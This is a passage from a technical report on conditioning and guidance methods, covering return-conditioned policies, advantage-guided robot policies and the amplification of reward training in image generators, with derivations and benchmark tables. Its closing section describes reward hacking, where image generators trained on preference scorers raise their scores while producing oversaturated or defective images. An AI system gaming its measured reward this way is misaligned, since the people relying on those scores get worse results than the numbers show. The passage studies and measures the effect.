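The guarantee therefore extends only to the return of the best recorded trajectory. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* that the data can make a higher return possible. In their example, three trajectories had returns of 80, 81 and 75, so a policy asked for a return within this range can achieve at most 81. A better sequence begins like the best trajectory and then switches to another action, but no recorded trajectory follows that sequence from start to finish. Combining parts of trajectories in this way is called stitching.

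A network might still stitch trajectories together when asked for an out-of-range return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point that moves around a walled plane and earns rewards at a goal. In the easier dataset, some trajectories began at the start and moved up, while others began on the left and moved to the goal. The dataset therefore contained returns from reaching the goal, but no trajectory from the start had earned one, so a request for such a return was out of range at the start.

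RvS did almost as well as methods based on dynamic programming, which estimate the value of individual steps and can combine them across trajectories. It followed the usual upward movement until it reached places from which recorded trajectories had reached the goal. There the request was back in range, so the high request did not produce this success. In a harder dataset, the researchers added trajectories that went right from the start, which made moving right the most common action, and RvS did no better than a policy that copied only the highest-return trajectories. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the policy "simply defaults to the behavior". The Decision Transformer failed even on the easier data, because it uses the whole history, and every trajectory with that history had continued to the top.

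More records of the same kind may not help. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, proved that a policy that sees only the current state and return label can fail to stitch together good parts of different trajectories, even in a deterministic environment with data that include every action in every state. Two environments with different rewards can produce identical sets of states, actions and return labels, so training on them can't distinguish the two environments. For any such method, there is a case in which the policy falls at least 0.5 short of the best possible return, with rewards of at most 1 per step.

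Both groups found ways to exceed the ceiling without requesting an out-of-range return. Zhou and colleagues train a model of the environment and use it to simulate new trajectories, so that the data contain better returns before conditioning begins. At every step, Liu and colleagues request the highest return that any recorded trajectory earned from the current state onward, rather than subtracting rewards from the initial target. They prove that this does at least as well as any standard in-range request when those returns are known exactly.

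### When a high return means good luck

Requesting a high return can also lower the return a policy earns when the request is within the range of the data. Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The data contain each action equally often, with an average return of 3. Every record with a return of 10 is a gamble, so a policy asked for 10 always gambles. It earns 1 on average, although it would have earned 5 every time if asked for 5.

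Collecting more records or making gambles rarer in the data would not change this. The formula gives no answer for a request of 12, but a network that has learned to play safe at 5 and gamble at 10 will probably gamble at 12 too. Nguyen and colleagues' remedy wouldn't prevent that, because the top 5% of these records are all winning gambles.

Sometimes no requested return makes the policy act optimally. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case with two possible returns, success and failure. If a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the records, and a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%, then successes from each action make up 9% of the records. A policy asked for success therefore chooses each action half the time. It succeeds in 50% of attempts, while always choosing the good action would succeed in 90%.

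That is still far better than the 18% success rate in the records. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) argues that this is the right way to judge the method. He proves that imitating the successful trajectories gives, to a first approximation, the largest improvement a policy can make within a certain distance of the behaviour policy. The data determine that distance through a quantity he calls action-influence. This is the variance of the available actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean, with each action weighted by how often the behaviour policy chooses it.

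At each state, action-influence equals both the size of the policy change and the relative improvement from changing one action at a time. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, action-influence is only 0.0001. Conditioning on success then raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. When exact success conditioning fails, it does so by changing the policy very little. It never makes the policy worse or introduces an action that the behaviour policy never takes. These guarantees don't extend to a network asked for a return outside the range of its data.

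Returns that vary in size must first be converted to success or failure. Russo shows that the guarantees carry over if the chance of counting a trajectory as a success is proportional to its return. In the gambling example, where the maximum return is 10, the safe action counts as a success 50% of the time and the gamble 10%. Conditioning on success raises the probability of playing safe from 1/2 to 5/6 and the average payoff from 3 to 4.33. Each further round multiplies the odds of playing safe by five. Adding 1 to the amplification weight w would have the same effect in this one-step problem.

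Engineers often set a threshold instead and count only returns above it as successes. With a threshold between 5 and 10, the policy always gambles, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 1. In Russo's formula, the gain from such a proxy equals the gain from the proportional conversion, times the square root of the ratio of their action-influences, times the correlation between their rankings of the actions. Here the threshold separates the actions 1.5 times as strongly, but the correlation is −1, so the proportional conversion's gain of 1.33 becomes a loss of 2.

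As the threshold rises, performance can improve and then decline in an inverted U, even with unlimited data and no error in the policy. In an example from Russo, one good option has an average reward of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and usually gives close to that. Each of the 99 volatile alternatives averages 0.5 but often gives nearly 0 or nearly 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the good option passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one 30%, so conditioning favours the good option more strongly than the proportional conversion does. At 0.99, the good option passes only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%, so conditioning makes the policy worse.

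### Language models asked for unseen scores

When a language model writes text, each new word is added to the words before it. Russo notes that this makes the process predictable, so luck can't affect what happens between one word and the next. Luck can still affect the score, for example when a reward model happens to overrate an answer.

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a direct counterpart to return conditioning, using a model with 8 billion parameters. During training, the prompt for each answer includes that answer's reward score as a number. After training, a user can put a high number into the same prompt template.

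Whether a model can respond sensibly to a number it didn't see in training depends partly on how the number enters the network. In *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) trained small transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one word at a time) on sentences of up to 20 words, then requested lengths from 21 to 30. The table shows how often the output had exactly the requested length.

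| Form of the number | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| A separate learned vector for each value | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| A fixed pattern of waves | 8.9% | 13.3% |
| The plain number | 93.3% | 62.2% |
| The plain number, repeated to fill a vector | 100.0% | 7.8% |

Separate vectors work badly for unseen values because training never adjusts those vectors. The plain number does better, and the task also suits it because the models receive a running count of the words written so far and only have to stop when the count matches the request.

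Sentiment was harder to extrapolate. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained models on reviews with two or more stars, then requested one-star reviews. The best LSTM succeeded 37% of the time and the best transformer 36%, according to a classifier that was only about 65% accurate. The researchers had expected trouble because extreme reviews use strong words that milder ones lack, so the training data would be missing vocabulary the models needed.

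Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, compared several ways of moving a review's sentiment past the training range. They trained on reviews rated from 2 to 4, then tried to rewrite reviews to score above 4.5 or below 1.5. One method put the desired score in the model's input. Another was GENhance, from *Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation* (2021), which changes the part of a text's internal representation that carries the sentiment. Their own method trains a model to make small edits that raise or lower the score slightly, and applies it ten times in a row. For some methods, a scorer trained only on the 2-to-4 range picked the best candidates.

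| Method | Success within the training range | Success beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Desired score in the input | 77.3% | 21.5% |
| GENhance, with scorer | 90.8% | 38.7% |
| Random edits, with scorer | 66.3% | 32.4% |
| Repeated small edits, no scorer | 94.7% | 37.6% |
| Repeated small edits, with scorer | 92.1% | 61.0% |

The model with the score in its input had the lowest success rate in the table beyond the training range, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. Padmakumar and colleagues trained it only on small edits and then asked for a large change in one step, and they acknowledge that larger edits in training might have helped. In the repeated method, each step requires only a small improvement, as in training, but the inputs still drift out of the training range as the edits accumulate, much as they do during guided image generation.

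The same method had less success farther from the data. In a protein design task, Padmakumar and colleagues measured stability on a scale where lower values are better, with training data that stopped at −4. With the scorer's help, 36.1% of the new proteins fell below −5, 9.8% below −6 and 1.9% below −7. The scorer guided the search reliably only down to about −5. In a second protein task, the scorer's predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.82 in the training range but only 0.34 on the test proteins beyond it. Adding the scorer in this task raised the share of proteins that beat the natural one only from 18.8% to 22.3%.

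## Raising the guidance weight in reinforcement learning policies

Engineers can also amplify a policy using only labels that appeared in its training. They train the policy with labels that mark good actions, then multiply the difference that such a label makes to its output. Frans and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions the amplified policy does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, whatever the amplification weight. They did not prove that a higher weight is better than a lower one, and in some of their experiments a higher weight did worse.

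### The policy-improvement argument

The argument relies on the advantage of an action, which compares it with what the reference policy usually does. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the reference policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the expected return from following the reference policy all along. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

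Frans and colleagues multiply the reference policy's probability for each action by f(A), where f is any bounded function that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises:

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) f(A(s, a))

In each state, this moves probability toward actions with higher Q, so the average Q under the new policy is at least V. By the policy improvement theorem, a policy that meets this condition in every state has a total return at least as high as the reference policy's.

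If two equally common actions have values of 4 and 6, their advantages are −1 and 1. If f doubles with each extra unit of advantage, the better action becomes four times as likely as the worse one, and the average value rises from 5 to 5.6.

If the policy is a diffusion or flow model that can predict actions with and without a label for good ones, guidance raises f to the power w:

π_w(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) f(A(s, a))^w

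The new factor is still non-negative and non-decreasing, so the proof holds for every w ≥ 0. At w = 3, the better action in the example is 64 times as likely as the worse one, and the average value is 5.97. When f is exponential, raising w has the same effect as lowering β, as before, except that the advantage replaces the reward. Engineers can train one network and then try several weights, while most competing methods need a new training run for each strength.

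### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes exact advantages and a sampler that draws exactly from π_w. In practice, diffusion samplers don't sample exactly from the amplified distribution, for actions or for images, and engineers estimate advantages with a network trained on recorded actions. These estimates are least reliable for rare states and actions, so practical versions of the argument also require the new policy to stay close enough to the reference to visit similar states. A higher weight makes this requirement harder to meet.

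Even with exact advantages and exact sampling, the proof compares each amplified policy only with the reference policy at w = 0. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The first gives a certain reward of 6. The second leads to another choice, between rewards of 10 and 0, which the reference policy makes at random, so its average reward is 5. The first path has an advantage of 0.5 and the second has an advantage of −0.5.

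With the same doubling function, the policy at w = 1 takes the uncertain path a third of the time and then nearly always chooses the 10, which gives an average return of 7.33. At w = 5 it takes that path only once in 33 attempts, and the average falls to 6.12. Both averages beat the reference policy's 5.5, as the proof requires. The higher weight does worse because the advantages measure how well each path turns out when the reference policy makes the later choice, and the amplified policy makes that choice much better. Avoiding this problem requires measuring the advantages again after the policy has improved.

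### Results at a weight of 3

Frans and colleagues made their most direct comparison using goals instead of advantage labels. They trained a policy to imitate the recorded actions that led to a given goal. As with requested returns, this multiplies each action's probability under plain imitation by a factor that grows with the action's chance of reaching the goal. This factor meets the conditions of the proof, and the policy as trained corresponds to w = 1. Amplifying it requires only a second prediction made without the goal, not a value function.

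The table compares success rates for some of the simulated tasks. In the last two rows, one policy chooses intermediate goals, another tries to reach them, and guidance amplifies both.

| Task | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Point in a giant maze | 4% | 30% |
| Robot arm with one cube, using camera images | 13% | 37% |
| Robot arm with two cubes, using camera images | 10% | 7% |
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 42% | 53% |
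| Point in a maze with teleporters | 46% | 41% |
| Humanoid in a medium maze, with intermediate goals | 23% | 64% |
| Point in a large maze, with intermediate goals | 75% | 57% |

A weight of 3 improved the average on 17 of the 24 tasks without intermediate goals, lowered it on 3 and left 4 unchanged. Many of the changes are small. The drop of 5 points in the maze with teleporters could be chance, because the standard deviation between training runs was 4 points at w = 1 and 8 points at w = 3. The gain in the giant maze is much larger than the variation between training runs.

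Frans and colleagues tried a range of guidance weights w. Success generally rose with w, but on some tasks it declined beyond a certain point. They found a similar pattern with advantage labels, where policies improved up to a "divergence point". They think the decline probably occurs because the policy moves too far from the data.

The network's design also affected how far they could raise the guidance weight. Using one shared network for the labelled and unlabelled predictions generally extrapolated better than using two separate ones, which they attribute to the shared internal representations. Another possible reason is that the two predictions from a shared network have errors in common, which cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

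### Why the weight matters with a yes/no label

For tasks with a value function, Frans and colleagues label an action 1 if its estimated advantage is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. They acknowledge that the weight should then make no difference in theory, because the label f(A) is always 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged. At every weight, the ideal policy drops the worse-than-average actions and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Yet they found that varying the weight could improve performance.

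The sampling process may explain part of this. Guidance acts on actions that still contain noise, when it is uncertain whether the finished action will be labeled 1. The probability of that label is therefore between 0 and 1, so raising it to a power changes it. A higher weight then pushes the action farther from the boundary between the two labels, much as guidance pushes images away from the boundary between classes.

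The network's own uncertainty would have a similar effect. Suppose its predictions imply a 90% chance that one action should be labelled 1 and a 60% chance for another. The label favours the more certain action by a factor of 1.5 at w = 1 and about 3.4 at w = 3. In both explanations, amplification favours actions that are clearly above average, so an action with a small but certain benefit can gain probability relative to one with a large but doubtful benefit.

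In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine (2026) tested this label on 26 simulated robot-arm tasks. They also trained a policy only on actions with positive advantages, which amounts to using the label at w = 1. On two tasks involving a pair of blocks, that policy succeeded 55.4% of the time. Guidance raised this to 76.5% at w = 15, the highest weight they tried. On a set of puzzle tasks, both methods succeeded only 1.5% of the time. The weight can matter a lot in practice, but the theory doesn't show how to choose it.

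### Matching a requested advantage

A yes/no label discards information about how good an action is. Labeling each action with its estimated advantage as a number keeps more of that information, but Zhou and Levine showed that conditioning the policy on a high advantage with ordinary guidance steers it toward the wrong target.

They assume that the label y equals the action's advantage plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The probability of label y for a given action is then proportional to exp(−(y − A)²/2σ²). By Bayes' rule, a policy conditioned on y multiplies the reference policy by this probability, and guidance raises the factor to the power w:

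π_w(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(−w(y − A(s, a))²/2σ²)

The factor is largest when the advantage equals the requested value y. If σ is 1 and the engineer requests an advantage of 2, an action with that advantage has a factor of 1. Actions with advantages of 0 and 4 have a factor of 0.14 at w = 1 and 0.0025 at w = 3. Raising w makes the policy match the requested value more closely, and it penalises an action that is better than requested as heavily as one that is equally far below.

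The guarantee from Frans and colleagues doesn't apply here because the factor falls once the advantage exceeds y. Engineers could avoid this by setting y higher than the advantage of any available action, but they would then face the same problem as when requesting returns beyond those in the data.

### Contrastive guidance

Zhou and Levine remove the conflict by comparing two labels, a high one y₊ and a low one y₋. At each sampling step, they compute

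unlabelled prediction + w × (prediction with y₊ − prediction with y₋)

They call this contrastive guidance. Under the same Gaussian assumption, the difference between the two labelled predictions is the gradient of

−(y₊ − A)²/2σ² + (y₋ − A)²/2σ² = (y₊ − y₋)A/σ² + a constant

Both squares contain the same A² term, so it cancels, and what remains rises in a straight line with the advantage. The target policy is therefore

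π_w(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(w(y₊ − y₋)A(s, a)/σ²)

This is the optimum of KL-penalised training with β = σ²/(w(y₊ − y₋)). With labels of 1 and −1, σ = 1 and w = 1, an action with an advantage of 4 becomes about 55 times more likely relative to one with an advantage of 2. Better actions always gain probability relative to worse ones, even when neither label exceeds the advantages in the data. Zhou and Levine scale the advantages in each state to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in their experiments, so labels of 1 and −1 are typical values.

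The derivation holds only for fully denoised actions, so applying it at every noise level is an approximation, as it is in ordinary guidance. The weight is also on a different scale here than elsewhere in this report, because w = 1 doesn't generally reproduce any prediction the network learned.

The formula for β is a poor guide to the actual strength of amplification. On one benchmark, the researchers used σ = 0.01 and weights of about 3, which give a β of roughly 0.00002. With a penalty this small, an exact sampler would almost always pick the best available action. They also found that σ = 0 works well, although the derivation requires noise in the labels. Real networks are evidently less sensitive to small differences between labels than the theory assumes, so engineers still have to find a suitable weight by trial and error.

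### Policies that ignore their labels

Both derivations assume that the policy responds to its advantage label. Zhou and Levine found that a policy trained in the usual way largely ignores it. When they replaced the true advantages with random ones, the training updates pointed in almost the same direction. Moving the label from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the policy's action less than half as much as drawing different starting noise. Across 20 tasks, requesting a higher advantage had effectively no influence on success. A transformer with more than twice as many parameters was no better.

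Part of the cause is that the data usually contain only one action for any given state. The network can learn to predict that action from the state alone, and the data don't show how the action should have changed with a different label. If the network's predictions barely change with the label, guidance has little useful signal to multiply.

Zhou and Levine changed the training so that one network learns the unlabelled prediction and a second learns only the correction for the label. They also drew seven extra actions per recorded state from the unlabelled policy, estimated their advantages with the value function, and trained the second network on these as well. Both changes made the policy more responsive and more successful. The extra actions have no recorded outcomes, though, so the method depends heavily on how accurately the value function estimates their advantages.

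### Benchmark results and the decline at large weights

The table gives average success rates from Zhou and Levine. The first four groups of tasks use "play" data, in which scripted robots pursue random goals. The last three use near-expert demonstrations.

| Tasks | Yes label, w = 1 | Yes label, best w | Numeric label, usual training | Contrastive guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 75.7% | 84.9% | 91.8% | 94.9% |
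| Two cubes | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Scene | 89.9% | 92.9% | 91.5% | 86.0% |
| Puzzle | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 79.3% |
| One block | 75.1% | 77.9% | 73.5% | 95.9% |
| Two blocks | 55.4% | 76.5% | 61.8% | 91.4% |
| Chamber | 48.7% | 61.8% | 46.3% | 73.3% |

Contrastive guidance gives the best result in six of the seven rows, with a very large gain on the puzzles. It does worst on the scene tasks, mainly because of one task where it succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 85% for the yes label at w = 1. EDP, a different method that trains a policy directly to raise its estimated value, reached 99.0% with one cube and 63.8% on the puzzles.

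The last column also includes the improved training, so the table can't show how much the sampling rule contributes. To find out, Zhou and Levine sampled from their improved policy with contrastive guidance, ordinary guidance, and a high label alone. All three did about equally well on the play data. On the demonstrations, contrastive guidance was significantly better, even though the researchers tuned the requested advantage for the other two methods. With a label alone, success dropped sharply at high requested advantages on every demonstration task and on the puzzles. Zhou and Levine attribute the drop to labels outside the range of the data, which is narrower for demonstrations.

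Contrastive guidance keeps the labels within the training range, but it can still push the actions outside it. Zhou and Levine report that too large a weight usually lowers performance, and their best weights were between 1 and 4. Errors in the value function are one likely reason. The target grows exponentially with the estimated advantage, so an overestimate raises an action's probability as much as a real improvement of the same size. If the value function overrates an action by one unit, the action becomes too likely by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

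A simpler method avoids extrapolation by drawing several actions from the unlabelled policy and keeping the one with the highest estimated value. With enough candidates, it slightly outperformed contrastive guidance on the play data, but it needed much more computation per action. On the demonstrations, it did worse than contrastive guidance even with many candidates.

### Advantage labels in real robots

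Engineers have begun to use advantage labels in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso.

The robots attempt a task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and its predictions are used to estimate the advantage of each recorded action. The policy then receives the text "Advantage: positive" if the estimate exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the person's actions are always labeled positive. Training omits the label from 30% of the examples to allow for guidance.

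Even so, Amin and colleagues normally run the model at w = 1, with the positive label and no amplification. They found that high weights can push actions to the edge of the range the model has learned and make the robot move too aggressively. Guidance also has no effect on the part of the model that generates its output one token at a time.

The engineers prefer to make the label more selective. In the first stage of training, they set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data count as positive, and later about 40% of the robot's own attempts. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where training on good demonstrations gave reliable but slow policies, they label only about 10% as positive. They add a moderate guidance weight, such as 1.5 to 2.5, where it helps. A stricter threshold and a higher weight both concentrate the policy on better actions, but with a stricter threshold the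 network trains on real examples of the behavior the engineers will request.

Training on the robots' own attempts more than doubled the number of successful espresso drinks and varied laundry items per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a stricter test that required a T-shirt to finish collar up, the final policy succeeded 97% of the time. Since w = 1 was the default in these evaluations, the gains came mainly from the labels and the new data. Repeating the cycle also updates the advantages as the policy improves, which reduces the problem in the two-path example. Two rounds raised hourly output by 50% for T-shirts and shorts and doubled it for boxes, although box output fell after the first round.

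A text label may be a weak way to convey the advantage. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used two other robots to compare a label in the written prompt with one fed directly into every layer of the network that generates movements. Over 30 attempts at each task, feeding the label in directly raised success from 70% to 90% for stacking bowls and from 40% to 56.7% for hanging a key. The differences are only six and five attempts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the direct label also changed the network's predictions more consistently, which fits the finding that policies tend to ignore their labels. Wang and colleagues achieved this improvement without raising a guidance weight.

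Other robot developers amplify the written instruction instead of an advantage label. The preference direction then represents following the instruction more closely, and it isn't based on any judgement of which actions work best. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a modest scale of 1.5. On a simulated benchmark that trains the model in tidy scenes and tests it in randomly altered ones, this raised the success rate from 70.7% to 74.0%. Amplifying the camera images together with the instruction gained little.

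*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) measures the effect of amplifying the difference between a policy that receives both the instruction and the camera images and one that receives only the images. For one of the robot models tested, stronger guidance improved success on combinations of skills and objects that nobody had demonstrated, but high strengths reduced its success on the combinations it had learned from demonstrations. The effect also varied substantially between models and training methods, so a scale that works for one robot may not work for another.

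## Amplifying human-preference training in image generators

After training an image generator, developers often train it further on a reward, such as a score that predicts which images people will like. Reinforcement Learning Guidance, a method from Jin and colleagues, amplifies the changes made by this further training. Moderate amplification usually raises the score used in training even more. It is harder to tell whether the images also improve, because most of the evidence comes from automated scores, which can rise while the images get worse.

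### Two models at every sampling step

At each sampling step, the versions of the generator from before and after reward training receive the same half-finished image and prompt, and the sampler applies the amplification formula to their two predictions. Both predictions use the prompt, so they differ only in what reward training changed. Ordinary guidance stays on at its usual scale, which was 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the sampler amplifies the effects of both the prompt and the reward training. Ordinary guidance already takes two network runs per step, so using two models doubles this to four.

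### Why amplification can replace retraining

The equivalence between amplifying by w and retraining with a KL penalty of β/w rests on the form of the training optimum. Training looks for the distribution p that maximises

average of R(x) − β × KL(p, p_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log p(x) − log p_ref(x) over images drawn from p. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one image to another can't improve the total, so the following expression must have the same value for every image:

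R(x) − β log p(x) + β log p_ref(x) = constant

Rearranging gives log p(x) = log p_ref(x) + R(x)/β, plus a constant. Amplification multiplies only the reward term by w, which is the same as dividing β by w. A weight below 1 therefore corrects a penalty that was too low.

The equivalence also implies that the average reward should increase with w at a rate of Var(R)/β, where Var(R) is the variance of the reward among the amplified model's images. Because variance is never negative, the trained reward should rise or level off.

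### Where the derivation fails

Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. The difference between the two models then reflects what the generator had learned so far, and no single value of β describes it.

Some training methods don't have this optimum. Developers trained several of the models in these experiments with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of images for each prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The spread of scores depends on the current model, so the quantity being maximised changes during training, whereas the derivation needs a fixed R(x). Jin and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO's optimum has a different form. Developers also sometimes train with no KL penalty, which makes β/w zero at every w, so the equivalence doesn't predict the effect of amplification.

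Sampling causes a further error, even after perfect training. A noisy image could still become many finished images, and the ratio between the trained and reference densities at that stage is the average of exp(R/β) over them. Amplification raises this average to the power w, whereas retraining at β/w would average exp(wR/β).

For example, suppose one noisy image is equally likely to become a picture with R/β = 0 or R/β = 2, while another is certain to become a picture with R/β = 1.2. At w = 3, retraining would favour the uncertain image by a factor of 5.5, but amplification favours it by only 2.0. Amplification thus gives too little weight to noisy images that might still turn out exceptionally well.

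### Gains and costs on measurable tasks

Jin and colleagues amplified a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that developers had trained to draw requested words. A text-recognition program read the words in each image. Accuracy is 1 minus the share of characters that would need correcting. The aesthetic score is a separate model's prediction of how highly people would rate the image's appearance, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10.

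| w | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.3% | 5.40 |
| 1 | 88.6% | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 91.0% | 5.13 |
| 2.2 | 92.1% | 5.07 |
| 2.8 | 93.0% | 5.00 |

Accuracy was still rising at the highest weight, but each point gained came with a larger drop in aesthetic score. Training added 34.3 points of accuracy and lowered the aesthetic score by 0.20. Raising the weight from 1 to 2.8 added only 4.4 more points and lowered the aesthetic score by another 0.20.

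GenEval tests whether images show the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. Accuracy on it rose from 93.20% at w = 1 to 94.35% at w = 1.4, then fell to 94.25% at w = 1.6. The test has 553 prompts, so that last difference is about half a prompt, and the exact location of the peak is uncertain.

The clearest decline came from a model rewarded for images that compress poorly. Its compressed files were 1.35 times as large as the original generator's at w = 1 and 1.43 times as large at w = 1.6, but only 1.37 times as large at w = 3. File size is an exact measurement, so a faulty scorer can't explain the fall. Under the equivalence, the trained reward can't fall, so at least one of the equivalence's assumptions probably fails here, although each figure averages only 180 images. The files from a model rewarded for small files kept shrinking as w rose, to 0.45 times the original size at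 w = 1, 0.18 at w = 1.6 and 0.17 at w = 2.2.

### Results on preference scores

The researchers used three automated scorers for human preferences. PickScore and ImageReward learned from people's judgements of images made from prompts, while the aesthetic score doesn't use the prompt. The table shows the results for a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with GRPO to raise PickScore. The last column shows how often ImageReward scored the amplified model's image higher than the original generator's.

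| w | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | ImageReward wins over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.75 | 5.97 | 0.99 | – |
| 1 | 23.29 | 6.45 | 1.40 | 82.7% |
| 1.4 | 23.48 | 6.54 | 1.40 | 82.7% |
| 1.8 | 23.56 | 6.60 | 1.41 | 80.8% |
| 2.4 | 23.58 | 6.66 | 1.39 | 77.5% |
| 2.8 | 23.56 | 6.68 | 1.36 | – |

The aesthetic score keeps rising, PickScore levels off, and the average ImageReward hardly changes up to w = 2.4. The win rate, however, fell between w = 1 and w = 2.4, as the share of images that scored no better than the original generator's grew from 17.3% to 22.5%. Larger gains on other images kept the average almost constant.

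Stable Diffusion 1.5, a weaker model, had more room to improve. Preference training had raised its PickScore by only 0.36, compared with 1.54 for the GRPO model. Amplifying the effect of that training to w = 2.4 raised ImageReward from 0.20 to 0.32 without lowering either of the other two scores.

In both Stable Diffusion 3.5 experiments, training changed the aesthetic score as a side effect, and amplification moved it further in the same direction. The score fell with training on text accuracy and rose with training on PickScore.

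### What the preference scores measure

Jin and colleagues relied on these automated scores and on example images, and did not ask people to rate the results. Their conclusions about human preference therefore depend on how accurately the scorers predict what people prefer.

*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced HPS v2 and the dataset behind it, which contains 798,000 human comparisons of images. The earlier dataset from *Human Preference Score* (2023) came with a warning that it represents the taste of a small part of the world's population and may be biased toward active members of one Discord channel. Experienced Stable Diffusion users also wrote many of that dataset's prompts.

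Other scorers besides HPS v2 also favour strong guidance as such. *Guidance Matters* found that ImageReward and the CLIP caption match also tended to rise with the guidance scale on Stable Diffusion XL, while the aesthetic score did not share this bias. The paper exempts PickScore in one place but includes it among the affected scores in another.

The bias can make new guidance methods look better than they are. *Guidance Matters* measures how far each method moves the prediction along the ordinary guidance direction, calls this the method's effective guidance scale, and compares the method with ordinary guidance at that scale. To expose the problem, the paper also introduces its own method, which creates a weakened prompt by blanking out random words. On 3,200 prompts, HPS v2 rated this method's images above those from ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5 in 67% of cases. The share fell to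 47% when ordinary guidance used the matching scale of 8.3.

Some of the improvement remained for Z-Sampling, which alternates between removing noise and partly restoring it. It won 91% of comparisons at the default scale and 72% at the matching scale of 12.4.

The opposite error also occurred with adaptive projected guidance, Sadat and colleagues' remedy for oversaturation. It won only 18% of comparisons with ordinary guidance when HPS v2 was the judge, but about half when they were judged by aesthetic score or caption match. Uglier images or a poorer match to the prompt therefore probably don't explain the losses under HPS v2. *Guidance Matters* attributes those losses to the method's less saturated colours.

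The scorers' bias toward stronger guidance may come from a real human preference. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) used a multimodal language model to compare images made at different guidance scales. Images made at a scale of 9 usually beat those made at 3, in agreement with a dataset of human choices. A scorer trained on such choices could learn that stronger guidance is better and apply that rule at scales where people would disagree. Scores don't always keep rising with guidance, though. Jiang and Ma found that ImageReward scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 peaked at a scale of 11.

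Jin and colleagues kept the guidance scale fixed while raising w, so this bias can't affect their results directly, but it could still affect them through the reward. If PickScore favours saturated images, training on it would make images more saturated, and amplification would make them even more saturated while PickScore kept rising.

Scorers also often rate images with broken objects above clean ones. For *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects. ImageReward gave the clean image the higher score in about two-thirds of the pairs. HPS did so in 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of this size. The aesthetic score was higher for the clean image in only 42%. The steady rise of the aesthetic score in Jin and colleagues' experiment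 is therefore poor evidence that amplified images are free of defects.

### What too much reward training does to images

Reward hacking means raising a measured score while making the intended result worse. It happens even in training without amplification. The equivalence between a larger w and a weaker KL penalty suggests that amplification should cause similar damage.

The kind of damage depends partly on the reward. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds images token by token instead of by diffusion, separately on several rewards. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images. Training on an object detector, or on a model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, produced simpler scenes with the object in the centre. All the rewards led to structural defects, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

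GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, rated images from the larger version of Janus-Pro for aesthetics and realism. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered the realism rating from 0.547 to 0.475. Oversaturation can therefore come from the reward as well as from strong guidance, and both may affect an amplified preference model.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the generator used for most of Jin and colleagues' results, and proposed a remedy, also called GARDO. The model was trained with GRPO on either text accuracy or GenEval. HPSv3 is a newer preference scorer, and diversity measures how much images from the same prompt differ.

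| Training | Trained score | Aesthetic score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% text, 63% GenEval | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, no KL penalty | 93% | 4.67 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text, β = 0.01 | 86% | 5.08 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 92% | 5.07 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no KL penalty | 95% | 4.80 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, β = 0.01 | 81% | 5.15 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 95% | 5.09 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

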